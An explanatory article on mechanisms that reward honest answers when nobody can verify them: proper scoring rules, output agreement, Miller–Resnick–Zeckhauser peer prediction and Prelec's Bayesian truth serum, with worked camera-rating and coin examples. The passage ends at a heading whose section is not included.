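# Peer prediction, the Bayesian truth serum and other ways to elicit honest answers without verification

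## The task of rewarding honest answers that nobody can check

Peer prediction is a family of methods for rewarding honest answers when nobody can check them. The methods score each respondent's report against other respondents' reports, and designers must find a score under which people do best by saying what they really saw or think. Economists and computer scientists call the wider problem "information elicitation without verification". Two papers from 2004 started most of the current work. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed the method that gave the family its name, and Drazen Prelec published the Bayesian truth serum, which also asks respondents to predict one another's answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 such mechanisms.

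When a shop asks a customer to rate a camera, there is no correct rating to compare hers with, and she has little reason to spend ten minutes on a careful one. When a university asks its researchers whether they have ever made up data, only the researcher answering knows the truth, and those who have done it would rather say no. A company may also ask a language model a question so hard that no available judge can reliably tell a right answer from a persuasive wrong one. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) try to handle this last situation in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*.

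The answer key can be missing for other reasons. Miller and colleagues mention facts that only an owner knows, such as how often a product breaks down, and outcomes that the respondent controls. For example, a member of an admissions committee who can veto an applicant can always make her own negative rating come true. Lehmann adds the effects of policies that a government did not adopt, forecasts that will not be settled in anyone's lifetime, and catastrophes after which a payment would be worth nothing. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) note in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* that the truth is sometimes available but costs too much to look up. Yu (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, takes examples from conference peer review and from the human feedback that developers use to train language models.

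Many people answer honestly without being paid. But a careful answer takes effort, and raters may hold back a bad review out of kindness or fear of retaliation. A flat fee changes little, since it pays the same for a careful answer, a careless one and a lie. Designers want a payment that makes honesty strictly better for the respondent than the alternatives.

### Signals, beliefs and scores

The theory describes all these cases in the same terms. A respondent's *signal* is the private observation or opinion that the designer wants her to report, such as how the camera worked for her or whether she made up data. All respondents start from a *common prior*, meaning the same beliefs about the world and about the signals that others are likely to receive. After receiving her signal, a respondent updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on evidence,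 to form a *posterior belief*. This includes beliefs about other people's signals as well as about the product. *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2012) gives the example of a buyer whose camera works well, who should then think it more likely that the next buyer's camera works well. All peer prediction relies on this link between one person's signal and her expectations about someone else's.

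The other basic tool is older and comes from weather forecasting and statistics. A *proper scoring rule* pays a forecaster for a probability forecast so that her expected payment is highest when she states her real belief. A simple payment can fail to do this. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%, and her employer pays her one dollar times the probability she gave to the weather that occurs. An honest forecast earns her 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 dollars on average. Claiming to be certain of rain earns her 0.70, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

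The logarithmic rule fixes this by paying the forecaster the natural logarithm of the probability she put on what happened. If she believes the probability is 70% and reports it, her expected score is 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.61. Reporting 90% would give her −0.76, and reporting 50% would give her −0.69. The scores are negative, but the employer can add a constant to all of them without changing which forecast does best. *Game-theoretic Mechanisms for Eliciting Accurate Information* (Faltings, 2023) gives a short general proof. Compared with reporting honestly, a forecaster who believes the probabilities *q* and reports *r* loses, on average, the sum of *q* ln(*q*/*r*) over the possible outcomes. That sum is zero when *r* equals *q* and positive otherwise. The proof assumes that she cares only about her average payment and not about risk.

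A scoring rule needs an outcome, though. A rain forecast can be checked against the next day's weather, but no later event shows whether a camera rating was honest. The designer can compare a rating only with the other raters' reports, so each rater's payment depends on what the others choose to say. This makes the survey a game, which is usually analyzed by looking for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no respondent gains by departing alone. The full term is Bayesian Nash equilibrium, because respondents have only probabilities for what the others have seen. In a *truthful equilibrium*, everyone reports their real signal. This is a weaker guarantee than a scoring rule gives, because it applies to a rater who expects the others to be honest, whereas the weather forecaster should be honest whatever her colleagues do.

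### A product rating in numbers

Most of the later ideas can be tried out on a small example from Miller and colleagues. A product is good or bad, with probability 0.5 each. A rater who tries it has either a high-quality experience, "h", or a low-quality one, "l". She sees "h" with probability 0.85 if the product is good and 0.45 if it is bad. Over all products, the probability of an "h" is therefore 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.65.

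Take a rater who saw "l". Good products produce an "l" 15% of the time and bad ones 55% of the time, so her belief that the product is good falls to (0.5 × 0.15) / 0.35, or about 0.21. What should she expect of another rater, her *peer*? If the product is good the peer sees "h" with probability 0.85, and if it is bad with probability 0.45. Weighting the two by her new beliefs gives 0.21 × 0.85 + 0.79 × 0.45, which is about 0.54. For a rater who saw "h", the belief that the product is good rises to (0.5 × 0.85) / 0.65, about 0.65, and the chance that her peer saw "h" comes to 0.71. (The 2004 working paper prints 0.51 at this step. That is a slip: the fractions beside it come to 0.71, and the authors use 0.71 in their later calculation.)

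The obvious way for the designer to pay respondents is *output agreement*, which pays two of them when their answers match. It has worked well in practice. In the ESP Game, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish introduced in 2004, two strangers look at the same picture, type words that describe it, and score points when they both type the same word. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) reports that the game collected labels for more than a hundred million images.

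Suppose that a match pays one dollar and that the peer reports honestly.

| The rater saw | Her belief that the product is good | Chance that her peer saw "h" | Average pay for saying "h" | Average pay for saying "l" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "h" | 0.65 | 0.71 | $0.71 | $0.29 |
| "l" | 0.21 | 0.54 | $0.54 | $0.46 |

The rater who saw "l" earns eight cents more, on average, by saying "h". Her bad experience makes her think the product is probably bad, but her best guess about her peer is still "h". In an everyday example from Faltings, a passenger's plane is eight hours late, but the airline has an excellent reputation, so the passenger maximizes the reward by praising it.

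Honesty is therefore not an equilibrium here. If both raters reason this way, both say "h" whatever they saw. That is an equilibrium, which researchers call *uninformative* because the reports do not depend on the signals. Two honest raters would match 62.5% of the time, but two who always say "h" match every time, so the designer pays more and learns nothing about the product.

Output agreement can still work in other cases. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) shows that honesty is an equilibrium if each respondent thinks her own observation is also the most likely one for a peer, even if respondents don't share a prior. The "l" rater above does not meet this condition. If bad products pleased only 15% of buyers, both kinds of rater would expect an honest report to match a peer's with a probability of about 0.75, so honest reports would pay best.

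Even then the result may be fragile. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, point out that people rarely see just "h" or "l". They form a finer impression and then reduce it to one of two answers. In the paper's main example, each person's impression is a number, made up of a shared part and some private noise, both centered on zero, and the designer asks for "high" whenever the number is above 0.1. A person whose number is 0.11 ought to say "high". But she thinks there is only about a 48% chance that her peer's number is above 0.1, so "low" pays better. Once people just above 0.1 switch, the effective cutoff moves up to 0.13, say, and those just above 0.13 face the same choice. The cutoff keeps climbing until everyone says "low". Only a cutoff of exactly zero is stable, and even then any small error starts it drifting.

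### What matching answers does elicit

The ESP Game produced useful labels even though output agreement does not reliably collect private signals. Waggoner and Chen argue that output agreement collects common knowledge instead. Something is common knowledge between two players if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. A player who recognizes the bird in a picture as a woodcock types "bird" if she doubts that her partner can recognize it too.

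The theorem makes few assumptions. Two players share a prior, and each knows what kinds of thing the other can tell apart but not what the other has seen. Both answer the same question, any set of beliefs determines one correct answer, and the payment falls strictly as the distance between the two answers grows. Then there is a strict equilibrium in which both players give the answer that would be correct for someone who had only their common knowledge. Both players work from the same information, so their answers always match, and anyone who departs from the shared answer is paid less.

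This is a problem for the camera raters. Whichever signal one rater saw, the other may have seen either, so they share only the prior, and an answer based on the prior is the same after an "l" as after an "h". Picture labels are less of a problem because most people can recognize a bird and know that others can too. The group also matters, since two ornithologists could safely type "woodcock".

The theorem guarantees that such an equilibrium exists, but not that players will find it. Waggoner and Chen give an example with three possible states of the world, with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The right answer is "star" in the first state and "triangle" in the other two. One player, Ben, can tell only whether the first state holds. His partner, Amanda, can tell only whether the third holds. If Amanda starts out honest, she says "triangle" in the third state and "star" otherwise. When Ben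 can rule out the first state, he knows that the answer is "triangle", but he also thinks there is a 58% chance of the second state, in which Amanda will say "star", so he says "star" too. He now says "star" in every state, and Amanda's best reply is to do the same. As a result, both say "star" in the third state even though both are certain that the answer is "triangle". For questions about the average of some quantity, such as the number of cells in a microscope image, this kind of reasoning does lead players to the common-knowledge answer if the payment is suitable, but no version of output agreement can guarantee this for questions about the median or the most likely value.

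Without further assumptions, no payment formula can elicit more than common knowledge. *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (Waggoner and Chen, 2013), a longer version of the work, considers one expert among people who cannot make the distinctions she makes. Their reports are the same whether she sees one thing or the other. If the payment formula is also the same in both cases, then whatever report pays her best in the first case also pays her best in the second, and she has no strict incentive to report the difference. Any method that pays for private signals must therefore either assume limits on what respondents might know or build knowledge of it into the payment formula.

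### Honest reports and true ones

So far "honest" has meant reporting one's signal or belief, and the belief may be wrong. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test for language models, measures honesty as the match between a model's statement and its belief, and separately measures accuracy as the match between its belief and the facts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a referee who wrongly believes there was a bribe and therefore makes a call that is honest but false. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) notes that a person can also be dishonest without saying anything false.

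Among the camera raters, 15% of those who try a good product see "l". A rater who sees "l" and reports it is honest, even though her report wrongly suggests that the product is bad. If she reports "h" because it pays better, she is dishonest, even though "h" describes the product correctly. Peer-prediction scores are meant to reward the honest report. They can hardly reward truth directly, since they are calculated only from reports, and if all raters share a mistaken impression, their honest reports will reflect it.

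Honesty is still worth paying for, because the designer can often find the truth by collecting enough honest reports. Among many honest raters, about 85% will report "h" if the product is good and about 45% if it is bad, so the share of "h" reports shows which it is. This depends on the raters' errors being independent. Some questions, however, have no single true answer. Faltings calls hotel and product reviews subjective data because reviewers apply different standards, and in such cases the designer wants to learn the spread of opinion.

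### What the designer has to work with

The right method depends on a few practical facts, starting with whether anyone can check even a small share of the answers. If so, Lehmann recommends scoring against the truth. A proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when each answer has only a small chance of being checked, because that chance multiplies every expected payment by the same number. A funder could ask for forecasts about whether ten studies will replicate, rerun one of them, and pay based on the forecasts for that one. Payments must grow as checks get rarer, so if only one answer in a hundred is checked, the payment must be a hundred times larger to give the same incentive. Faltings cites a design that gets much more out of a single check by combining it with comparisons between respondents, so that honesty pays whatever the others do.

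When answers can't be checked, it helps to ask many similar questions. The designer can measure how often two people agree across different questions, where agreement can only reflect habit, and reward them for agreeing more often than that on the same question. A small number of questions can be enough. Aznag and colleagues studied payments for two respondents that never reward scrambling one's signals and average zero when the two sets of reports are unrelated. With two possible answers and a fixed number of shared questions, the only such payment for three or fewer questions is zero, but for four there is exactly one nonzero payment, up to scale. This approach assumes that respondents treat all the questions alike, which is more plausible for a sensor than for a person reviewing restaurants.

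Mechanisms also differ in how many respondents they need. Output agreement needs two. The original Bayesian truth serum assumes a very large crowd, because it compares predictions with the actual frequencies of answers. Later designs need far fewer people, and *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2024) describes one for three people who each answer a single question.

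The remaining difficulty is the prior, meaning what respondents believed beforehand. A designer who knows it can work out, as in the camera example, what each signal implies about a peer. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings. Witkowski and Parkes object that this is circular, because if the past raters were honest without a payment scheme, none was needed, and if they were not, their ratings are the wrong data. A designer who does not know the prior can ask respondents to predict one another's answers, though this makes the questionnaire longer and odder. Miller and colleagues instead assume a known prior, which lets the designer treat each rating as a forecast of the next one.

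## Scoring a report by how well it predicts another person's report

Under output agreement, the camera rater who saw "l" does better by lying because "h" is still her best guess about her peer's report. Miller and colleagues avoid this by paying her according to how well a forecast predicts the peer's report. She reports only "h" or "l", and the designer uses her report to calculate the forecast, which is what a person who saw that signal should expect another rater to report.

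The designer begins by calculating one forecast for each possible report. In the running example, a report of "h" stands for a 71% chance that the peer says "h", and a report of "l" stands for a 54% chance. Once the ratings are in, the designer picks a peer for each rater (the paper's term is "reference rater"), looks up what the peer reported, and applies a proper scoring rule to the forecast. The logarithmic rule gives these scores:

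| The rater says | Forecast that the peer says "h" | Score if the peer says "h" | Score if the peer says "l" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "h" | 71% | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| "l" | 54% | −0.62 | −0.77 |

Saying "h" makes the more confident forecast, so the rater loses little if the peer also says "h" and a lot if the peer says "l". If the rater saw "l", her expected score is 0.54 × (−0.62) + 0.46 × (−0.77) = −0.69 for honestly saying "l" and 0.54 × (−0.34) + 0.46 × (−1.24) = −0.75 for saying "h" (−0.76 without intermediate rounding). A rater who saw "h" expects −0.60 if she honestly says "h" and −0.67 if she says "l". Both kinds of rater now do best by telling the truth, provided they expect their peers to do so.

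### Why honesty is an equilibrium

The method depends on a condition called *stochastic relevance*. One rater's signal is stochastically relevant for another's if each value it can take leads her to a different probability distribution for the other's signal. The camera example meets this condition because the two probabilities, 71% and 54%, differ.

To prove this, suppose the peer is honest and the rater has seen the signal *s*. Let *g*(*x*|*s*) be the probability she now assigns to the peer having seen *x*, and therefore reporting it. If she announces *a*, the designer scores the forecast *g*(·|*a*), and her expected payment is the sum over all *x* of *g*(*x*|*s*) × *R*(*x*|*a*), where *R*(*x*|*a*) is the score of that forecast when the peer reports *x*. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, this sum is highest only when the forecast equals her real belief, *g*(·|*s*). By stochastic relevance,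 only the announcement *s* produces that forecast, so any other announcement has a strictly lower expected payment. The same argument applies to every rater, so honesty is a strict equilibrium. Other equilibria exist, and some dishonest ones pay more.

Frongillo and Witkowski (2017) note in *A Geometric Perspective on Minimal Peer Prediction* that stochastic relevance is also necessary. If two signals led to the same forecast, the designer would pay the same for both reports, and the rater would have no reason to choose the right one. Miller and colleagues prove that this happens for only a vanishingly small share of possible priors and signal probabilities. But nearly identical forecasts are almost as bad. If bad cameras pleased 84% of buyers and good ones 85%, both forecasts would be about 84.5%, and the designer would have to multiply the payments enormously before raters cared which report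 they gave.

A designer can also break the link by accident. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a work on using language-model agents for research in economic theory, describes a failed attempt to reward honest grading. The scheme compared each grade with a statistic that was, by construction, independent of the grader's signal. She could not use her signal to predict the number that would determine her pay, so she could do at least as well by giving everyone the same grade. An internal reviewer rejected the scheme.

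The idea comes from auction theory. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) showed when a seller can use information that bidders have about one another, and that she lacks, to earn as much as if she knew what every bidder was willing to pay. *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) later showed that whether sellers can usually do this depends on which family of priors one allows. Miller and colleagues applied the idea to reviews, with proper scoring rules as the payments.

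### Paying for effort without charging anyone

So far we have assumed that the rater already has her signal. Suppose instead that she has to try the camera to get it, and that trying it properly takes a dollar's worth of her time. If she skips the trial, she still believes that 65% of raters see "h", and her best report is "h", which scores −0.656 on average. If she tries the camera and reports honestly, she averages −0.632. The difference is only 0.0241, because the trial changes her report just 35% of the time, when she sees "l", and the change then raises her expected score by 0.069.

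Honest reporting remains the best strategy when every score is multiplied by the same positive number, so the designer can scale up the payments until effort is worthwhile. Effort costs a rater $1 and raises her expected score by 0.0241, so the multiplier has to exceed 1/0.0241, or about 41.5. With a multiplier of $42, a careful rater expects to be paid $1.01 more than a lazy one, which just covers the cost of her effort.

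With these scores alone, however, she would pay the designer between $14 and $52. Miller and colleagues add a constant equal to the worst possible penalty, $52.21, so that no payment is negative. This makes the scheme expensive, because an honest rater now collects $25.66 on average for a dollar's worth of work.

The designer can lower the average payment by letting the constant depend on what the peer said, which the rater can't influence. Frongillo and Witkowski use this freedom to find the strongest reward for effort that a budget allows. In the camera example, the rater now gets $11.92 if both raters say "h", $19.99 if both say "l", and nothing if they differ. The average payment falls to $8.76, and the incentives don't change. In this form, peer prediction is output agreement with a higher payment for agreeing on the answer that people expect less.

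*Robust Incentive-Compatible Feedback Payments*, by Jurca and Faltings, replaces the scoring-rule formula with a computer search for the cheapest payments that keep honest reporting the best choice. For the camera, that search would give $8.75 for a match on "h" and $16.25 for a match on "l", and the average payment would be about $6.69.

A designer with no budget can make the raters pay one another. Each rater receives her own score minus another rater's score that her report can't affect. This takes at least three raters. Equally good raters then break even on average, which doesn't cover their dollar of effort. A rater who knows that her impressions are unusually noisy expects to lose. Miller and colleagues suggest collecting a deposit so that raters who lose can't leave without paying, or using points instead of money.

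The choice of scoring rule matters fairly little. The logarithmic rule is the simplest, and if quality and errors follow a bell curve, its payments have a variance about a fifth lower than those of the quadratic rule (a common alternative based on squared probabilities) for the same effort. But its penalties grow without limit as the forecast probability of an event approaches zero, so it suits questions where every answer is reasonably likely. A 1973 experiment that Miller and colleagues cite found that people gave essentially the same probabilities under the different rules.

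Ratings usually arrive one at a time, and later raters may see the earlier ones. The designer can update the forecasts after each report and score each rater against the next. But the last rater has no successor and so no reason to be honest. The rater before her then has no reliable report to predict, and the incentive to be honest can fail for each earlier rater in turn, back to the first. To prevent this, the designer can keep the final three reports secret until all are in, and score those raters against one another in a ring.

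### Where the designer's numbers come from

The rater's task is easy because the designer does the harder work of calculating the forecasts. To do this, the designer must know the prior and the signal probabilities (how often each kind of product leads to an "h"). The raters must also share these beliefs, or at least accept the designer's version.

Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior and the signal probabilities from past ratings. A site could sort its old products into nine classes, according to whether about 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of their ratings were "h". The share of products in each class is the prior, and the class's percentage is the probability of an "h" signal. In the paper's illustration, 30% of products fall in the middle class and the rest are spread evenly on both sides, so a new product has a 50% chance of an "h". One "h" report raises the forecast for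 the next rater to 59%, and an "l" after it brings the forecast back to 50%.

Unpaid past ratings may be dishonest, which is a serious objection to relying on them, but it doesn't rule out every source of data. A shop that has had a sample of its products tested in a laboratory could compare the results with what buyers of those products privately experienced, if it has a trustworthy record of that. More often, the designer will have to learn from the reports it is paying for. Witkowski and Parkes (2013), in *Learning the Prior in Minimal Peer Prediction*, estimate the frequency of each signal from those reports and delay payment until the estimate is accurate enough for honesty to be strictly best.

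*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) studies a designer who starts with no knowledge of people's beliefs. The designer runs many rounds, overpays at first to keep honesty attractive under a wide range of possible beliefs, and cuts the payments as the range narrows. The reports stay truthful with high probability, and the total cost of learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average cost of learning per round shrinks toward zero. The method assumes that respondents care only about the current round's payment, but a rater who returns every week might lie early to raise her later pay.

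### When the prior is wrong

Suppose the designer sets the camera payments assuming that half of all products are good, but buyers have heard that the factory has improved and think 80% are. A buyer who sees "l" now believes there is a 66% chance that her peer saw "h". Under the designer's logarithmic scores, reporting honestly earns her −0.67 on average, while saying "h" earns −0.65. She therefore says "h", as do the buyers who saw "h", so the designer again gets the same report from everyone.

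It took a large error in the designer's assumed prior to make lying the better choice. Under these payments, a rater should say "h" if she thinks the chance of an "h" from her peer is above about 63%, and "l" if she thinks it is below. Honesty stays best as long as raters who saw "h" are above that threshold and raters who saw "l" are below it. This is true for any shared prior between about 29% and 74%, although the reward for effort shrinks toward the ends of the range. Frongillo and Witkowski show that, in general, the method only requires each signal to leave the rater's beliefs in the right region, so the designer's numbers don't have to be exact.

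Payments cut to save money tolerate much less error in the assumed prior, especially when lying brings an outside benefit. In an example from Jurca and Faltings, 80% of products are good. Good products please 90% of buyers and bad ones 20%. Submitting a report costs the buyer 1% of the product's price, and a false report brings her an outside gain worth 5%. The cheapest payments that support honesty are 8.3% of the price when both reports are high and 15% when both are low. A buyer who has a bad experience but believes that 82% of products are good sees a 45% chance that her peer's experience was good. As a fraction of the price, she expects 0.55 × 0.15 = 0.082 from reporting honestly and 0.45 × 0.083 + 0.05 = 0.087 from lying. A difference of two percentage points in the prior is enough to make her lie, because the cheapest payments leave no margin for error.

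A designer can pay more to make the scheme tolerate errors in the assumed prior. Jurca and Faltings compute payments that keep honest reporting optimal for every prior within a chosen distance of the designer's. Across 2,000 randomly generated problems, tolerating errors of up to ten percentage points made the scheme roughly ten times as expensive. They note that their constraints were stricter than necessary, so robustness probably costs less than this.

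### Raters who know or want something else

Miller and colleagues suggest that raters whose priors differ from the designer's should also report their priors, so that the designer can calculate each rater's forecast. Raters need to do this before trying the product, because a rater who reports her prior afterward can combine a false prior with a false signal to produce the same forecast as her honest report would. In Witkowski and Parkes's example, a rater who believes that a product is good with probability 0.70 and has a bad experience earns the same by claiming a prior of about 0.06 and a good experience.

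If she has any outside reason to lie, she will strictly prefer the false combination. Jurca and Faltings calculate that their buyer, who believes 82%, could roughly double her expected income, from 0.088 to 0.176, by declaring 11% and a good experience. So the designer has to collect the prior before the rater sees the product. A travel site can do this at the time of booking, but a shop that doesn't control the sale may find this hard. The rater also has more work to do, because she must state several probabilities where she previously gave a one-word answer.

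Differences in taste are easier to handle if the designer can observe them. Fans of action films and fans of romantic comedies will rate the same film differently, so the designer estimates signal probabilities separately for each group and uses them to forecast the particular peer's report. The recommendation systems that many sites already run could supply such forecasts.

This method doesn't work when a rater knows something extra about her peer. On a grant panel, an economist may have her own view of a proposal and also a good idea of how the computer scientists will rate it. If the designer asks only for her own view, she may shade it so that the resulting forecast better matches the computer scientists' ratings. Miller and colleagues compare her to the "yes man" in a 1993 model by the economist Canice Prendergast, an employee who has his own information about a decision and also some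 idea of what the boss thinks. No scoring rule can extract only the employee's own information about the decision. The best remedy they offer is to ask about everything that would help predict the peer's report, for example by having each panelist rate the proposal from the standpoint of each discipline.

Raters' impressions may also be finer than the answers they can choose from. For products that are simply good or bad, Miller and colleagues show how to divide a continuous range of impressions into intervals so that reporting the right interval is an equilibrium. Each interval covers an equal range of the rater's belief that the product is good, so the intervals can cover quite unequal ranges of impressions, though other divisions may work too. They leave open whether this works with more than two kinds of product. Frongillo and colleagues found that the cutoff between two answers tends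 to drift under well-known mechanisms. They designed a new mechanism with more stable cutoffs, which gives the designer some choice about where to set them.

Conflicts of interest require larger payments. Suppose the camera's seller offers the rater $5 for an "h". An honest rater still collects the $5 in the 65% of cases where the camera works well, so always saying "h" brings in an extra $1.75 on average and saves the $1 cost of effort. To make up this $2.75, the designer has to raise the multiplier from 42 to about 114, which raises the average payment from $8.76 to about $24. The designer has to guess the size of the bribe, and Miller and colleagues point out that payments this large may also lead reviewers to put in more effort than the review is worth. Where possible, it is cheaper to choose reviewers at random, keep them anonymous and exclude those with a stake.

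All these calculations assume that raters care only about their average payment. A risk-averse rater may prefer a report that pays less on average but varies less. If the designer knows how she values money, he can adjust the payments to offset her risk aversion. If he doesn't know, he can pay in lottery tickets, replacing a payment of $19.99 with a 40% chance of $50. Someone who maximizes expected utility wants the highest chance of winning, however risk-averse she is about money. Experiments suggest that lottery payments work imperfectly, and better when people understand the procedure. Scoring each rater against many peers and paying her the average also reduces the risk, though it can't remove the part that comes from not knowing whether the product is good.

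### When to use it

Frongillo and Witkowski prove that every honest mechanism that uses only answers to a single question, including output agreement where it works, is peer prediction with some scoring rule. A designer limited to such mechanisms therefore gives up nothing by choosing peer prediction. But the designer has to know the prior, which limits the method's use. Witkowski and Parkes wrote in 2012 that they knew of no practical application, and Han and colleagues still describe the assumption of a known prior as a gap between most of these mechanisms and real use.

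The method is the right choice when respondents should give a single short answer and the designer has a well-founded estimate of how each answer predicts the next person's. A long, trustworthy record of similar products helps. So does a public summary of that record, since raters who have read it will probably start from beliefs close to the designer's. Raters must also trust the designer to calculate the payments correctly, because few will check. The designer should spend some of the budget on a margin for error, because the cheapest payments fail if raters' beliefs differ even slightly from the designer's. A new kind of product has no record of similar products to draw on, and its buyers may well know more about one another than the designer does.

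## Asking for an answer and a prediction of other people's answers

A designer who doesn't know what respondents believe about one another can ask them. In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, each person answers two questions. The first is a multiple-choice question about her own experience or opinion. The second asks for a *prediction report*, her estimate of the share of respondents who will choose each answer. A buyer might say that her camera worked badly and that she expects 54% of buyers to say theirs worked well. The respondents must still share a prior, but the designer no longer needs to know it.

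The extra question is hard to avoid. In the running example, a buyer who has a bad experience with a well-regarded camera thinks there is a 54% chance that her peer had a good one. Someone who has a good experience with a poorly regarded camera could easily think the same. If the designer pays both of them according to their own answer and a peer's, each possible answer has the same expected payment for both. They can't both do strictly better by telling the truth, because the truth is "l" for one and "h" for the other. Radanovic and Faltings (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*, prove more generally that if respondents answer only one question, no payment formula makes honesty an equilibrium for every prior they might share, however many other answers the formula uses.

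### The two parts of the score

For each answer *k*, the designer works out the share of respondents who gave it, *a*(*k*), and the average share that respondents predicted, *p*(*k*). The average is a geometric mean, which means averaging the logarithms of the predictions and converting back. A respondent who gave answer *k* receives the *information score*:

ln( *a*(*k*) / *p*(*k*) )

This is positive when the answer is more common than the crowd predicted. Prelec calls such an answer "surprisingly common". It need not be the majority answer. If 30% of people give an answer and the average prediction is 20%, everyone who gives it gains ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

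The other part is a penalty for a poor prediction report. If the respondent predicted a share *y*(*k*) for each answer, her *prediction score* is the sum over all answers of:

*a*(*k*) × ln( *y*(*k*) / *a*(*k*) )

A perfect prediction scores zero and any other scores less. This is a slightly different form of the logarithmic scoring rule, so a respondent does best by reporting the shares she really expects. The designer multiplies the prediction score by some positive weight and adds it to the information score. With a weight of one, everybody's scores add up to zero whatever they report, so any points one respondent gains are lost by others. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses this version as a training reward for a language model.

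A Bayesian respondent expects her honest answer to be surprisingly common because she treats her own opinion as a sample of one. Buyers who saw "l" expect 46% of reports to be "l", while buyers who saw "h" expect only 29%, so the crowd's average prediction must fall between these figures. A buyer who saw "l" therefore thinks that the others will underestimate how common "l" is and overestimate "h". A buyer who saw "h" thinks the reverse. Each expects her own answer to be more common than the crowd predicts, even if she knows that she is in the minority.

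### Prelec's coin

Prelec's coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads every time. Everyone in a very large crowd tosses it once in private and reports the result.

A person who tossed tails knows that the coin is fair and predicts 50% heads. A person who tossed heads raises her probability that the coin always lands heads from 1/2 to 0.5/0.75, or 2/3. She therefore predicts 83.3% heads (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.833) and 16.7% tails.

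Suppose the coin is in fact fair. Half the crowd tossed heads and predicted that the share of heads would be 0.833, and the other half tossed tails and predicted 0.5. The geometric mean of the predictions is √(0.833 × 0.5) = 0.645 for heads and √(0.167 × 0.5) = 0.289 for tails. The actual share is 0.5 for each, so "heads" scores ln(0.5/0.645) = −0.255 and "tails" scores ln(0.5/0.289) = 0.549.

If the coin always lands heads, everyone tosses heads and predicts that a share of 0.833 will answer "heads". That answer scores ln(1/0.833) = 0.182. If only one person says "tails", the actual share of that answer is essentially zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

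| Answer | Score if the coin is fair | Score if it always lands heads | Expected by someone who tossed tails | Expected by someone who tossed heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | −0.26 | 0.18 | −0.26 | 0.04 |
| "Tails" | 0.55 | −∞ | 0.55 | −∞ |

Someone who tossed tails is certain that she is in the first column, so she scores 0.55 if she is honest and −0.26 if she lies. Someone who tossed heads assigns the two columns probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. If she is honest, her average score is 1/3 × (−0.255) + 2/3 × 0.182 = 0.036. If she lies, she has a two-in-three chance of an unlimited loss.

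The same calculation for the camera gives less extreme numbers. In a very large crowd, a buyer who saw "l" expects an information score of 0.15 if she says "l" and −0.19 if she says "h". A buyer who saw "h" expects 0.04 if she says "h" and −0.34 if she says "l". The disappointed buyer, who did better by lying under output agreement, now does better by telling the truth. The designer has used none of the probabilities that the original peer prediction method requires.

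### What Prelec proved

Prelec's theorem assumes an unlimited number of respondents and has three parts. Honest answers together with honest predictions form a strict equilibrium. No other equilibrium gives respondents a higher expected information score. And if the designer gives the prediction score a weight of one, each person's total score in the truthful equilibrium equals the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual distribution of opinion in the population (such as half heads and half tails), plus a constant that is the same for everyone.

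The coin example can be used to check the third part. If the coin is fair, people who tossed tails gave this state a probability of 1 and people who tossed heads gave it 1/3, so their scores should differ by ln 3, or 1.10. A person who tossed tails has an information score of 0.55 and loses nothing on her prediction, since 50% was correct. A person who tossed heads has an information score of −0.26 and loses another 0.29 for predicting 83%, which makes her total −0.55. The difference is 1.10, as expected. The serum therefore gives the best-informed people the highest scores without anyone checking an answer. The surprisingly popular rule builds on this property.

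The proof that honesty wins is a proper scoring rule argument in disguise. Write ω for the actual state of the world. For another respondent who holds opinion *k*, Bayes' rule gives:

*a*(*j*) / P(*j* | *k*) = P(ω | *j*, *k*) / P(ω | *k*)

The left side is the actual share of answer *j* divided by the share that this respondent predicted. The right side is the factor by which her belief in the true state would grow if she learned that one more person held opinion *j*. The information score for answering *j* is the average of the logarithm of this factor over everyone in the crowd. In the coin example, if the coin is fair, half the crowd tossed heads, and learning of one tails would raise their belief in a fair coin from 1/3 to 1, so the logarithm is ln 3. The other half tossed tails and already know the coin is fair, so their logarithm is 0. The average is 0.55, the score for "tails" in the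 table.

So a respondent's answer serves as evidence for a randomly chosen other person, and the designer pays her by the logarithmic rule for how good that person's forecast of ω becomes. Suppose she holds opinion *i* and the other person holds *k*. If she answers *i*, the other person will forecast P(ω | *i*, *k*), which is what she would believe herself if she learned *k*. Under a proper scoring rule, she expects to earn most when the forecast matches her own belief, so she should answer *i*. This is true whatever *k* is, so she doesn't need to know whom she is informing. The argument works for any number of possible answers. It also covers some unusual priors under which the people who predict the highest share for an opinion are not those who hold it.

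*Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) shows that a designer has little room to use a formula simpler than logarithms. Suppose the designer does not know the prior but wants honesty to be an equilibrium, and wants equilibrium pay to depend only on the probabilities that respondents gave to the actual state. Under some further technical conditions, the difference between two people's pay must then be proportional to the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. The paper also shows that the serum's only strict equilibria are truth-telling and relabelings of it, such as everyone calling heads "tails" and tails "heads".

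### What the serum assumes

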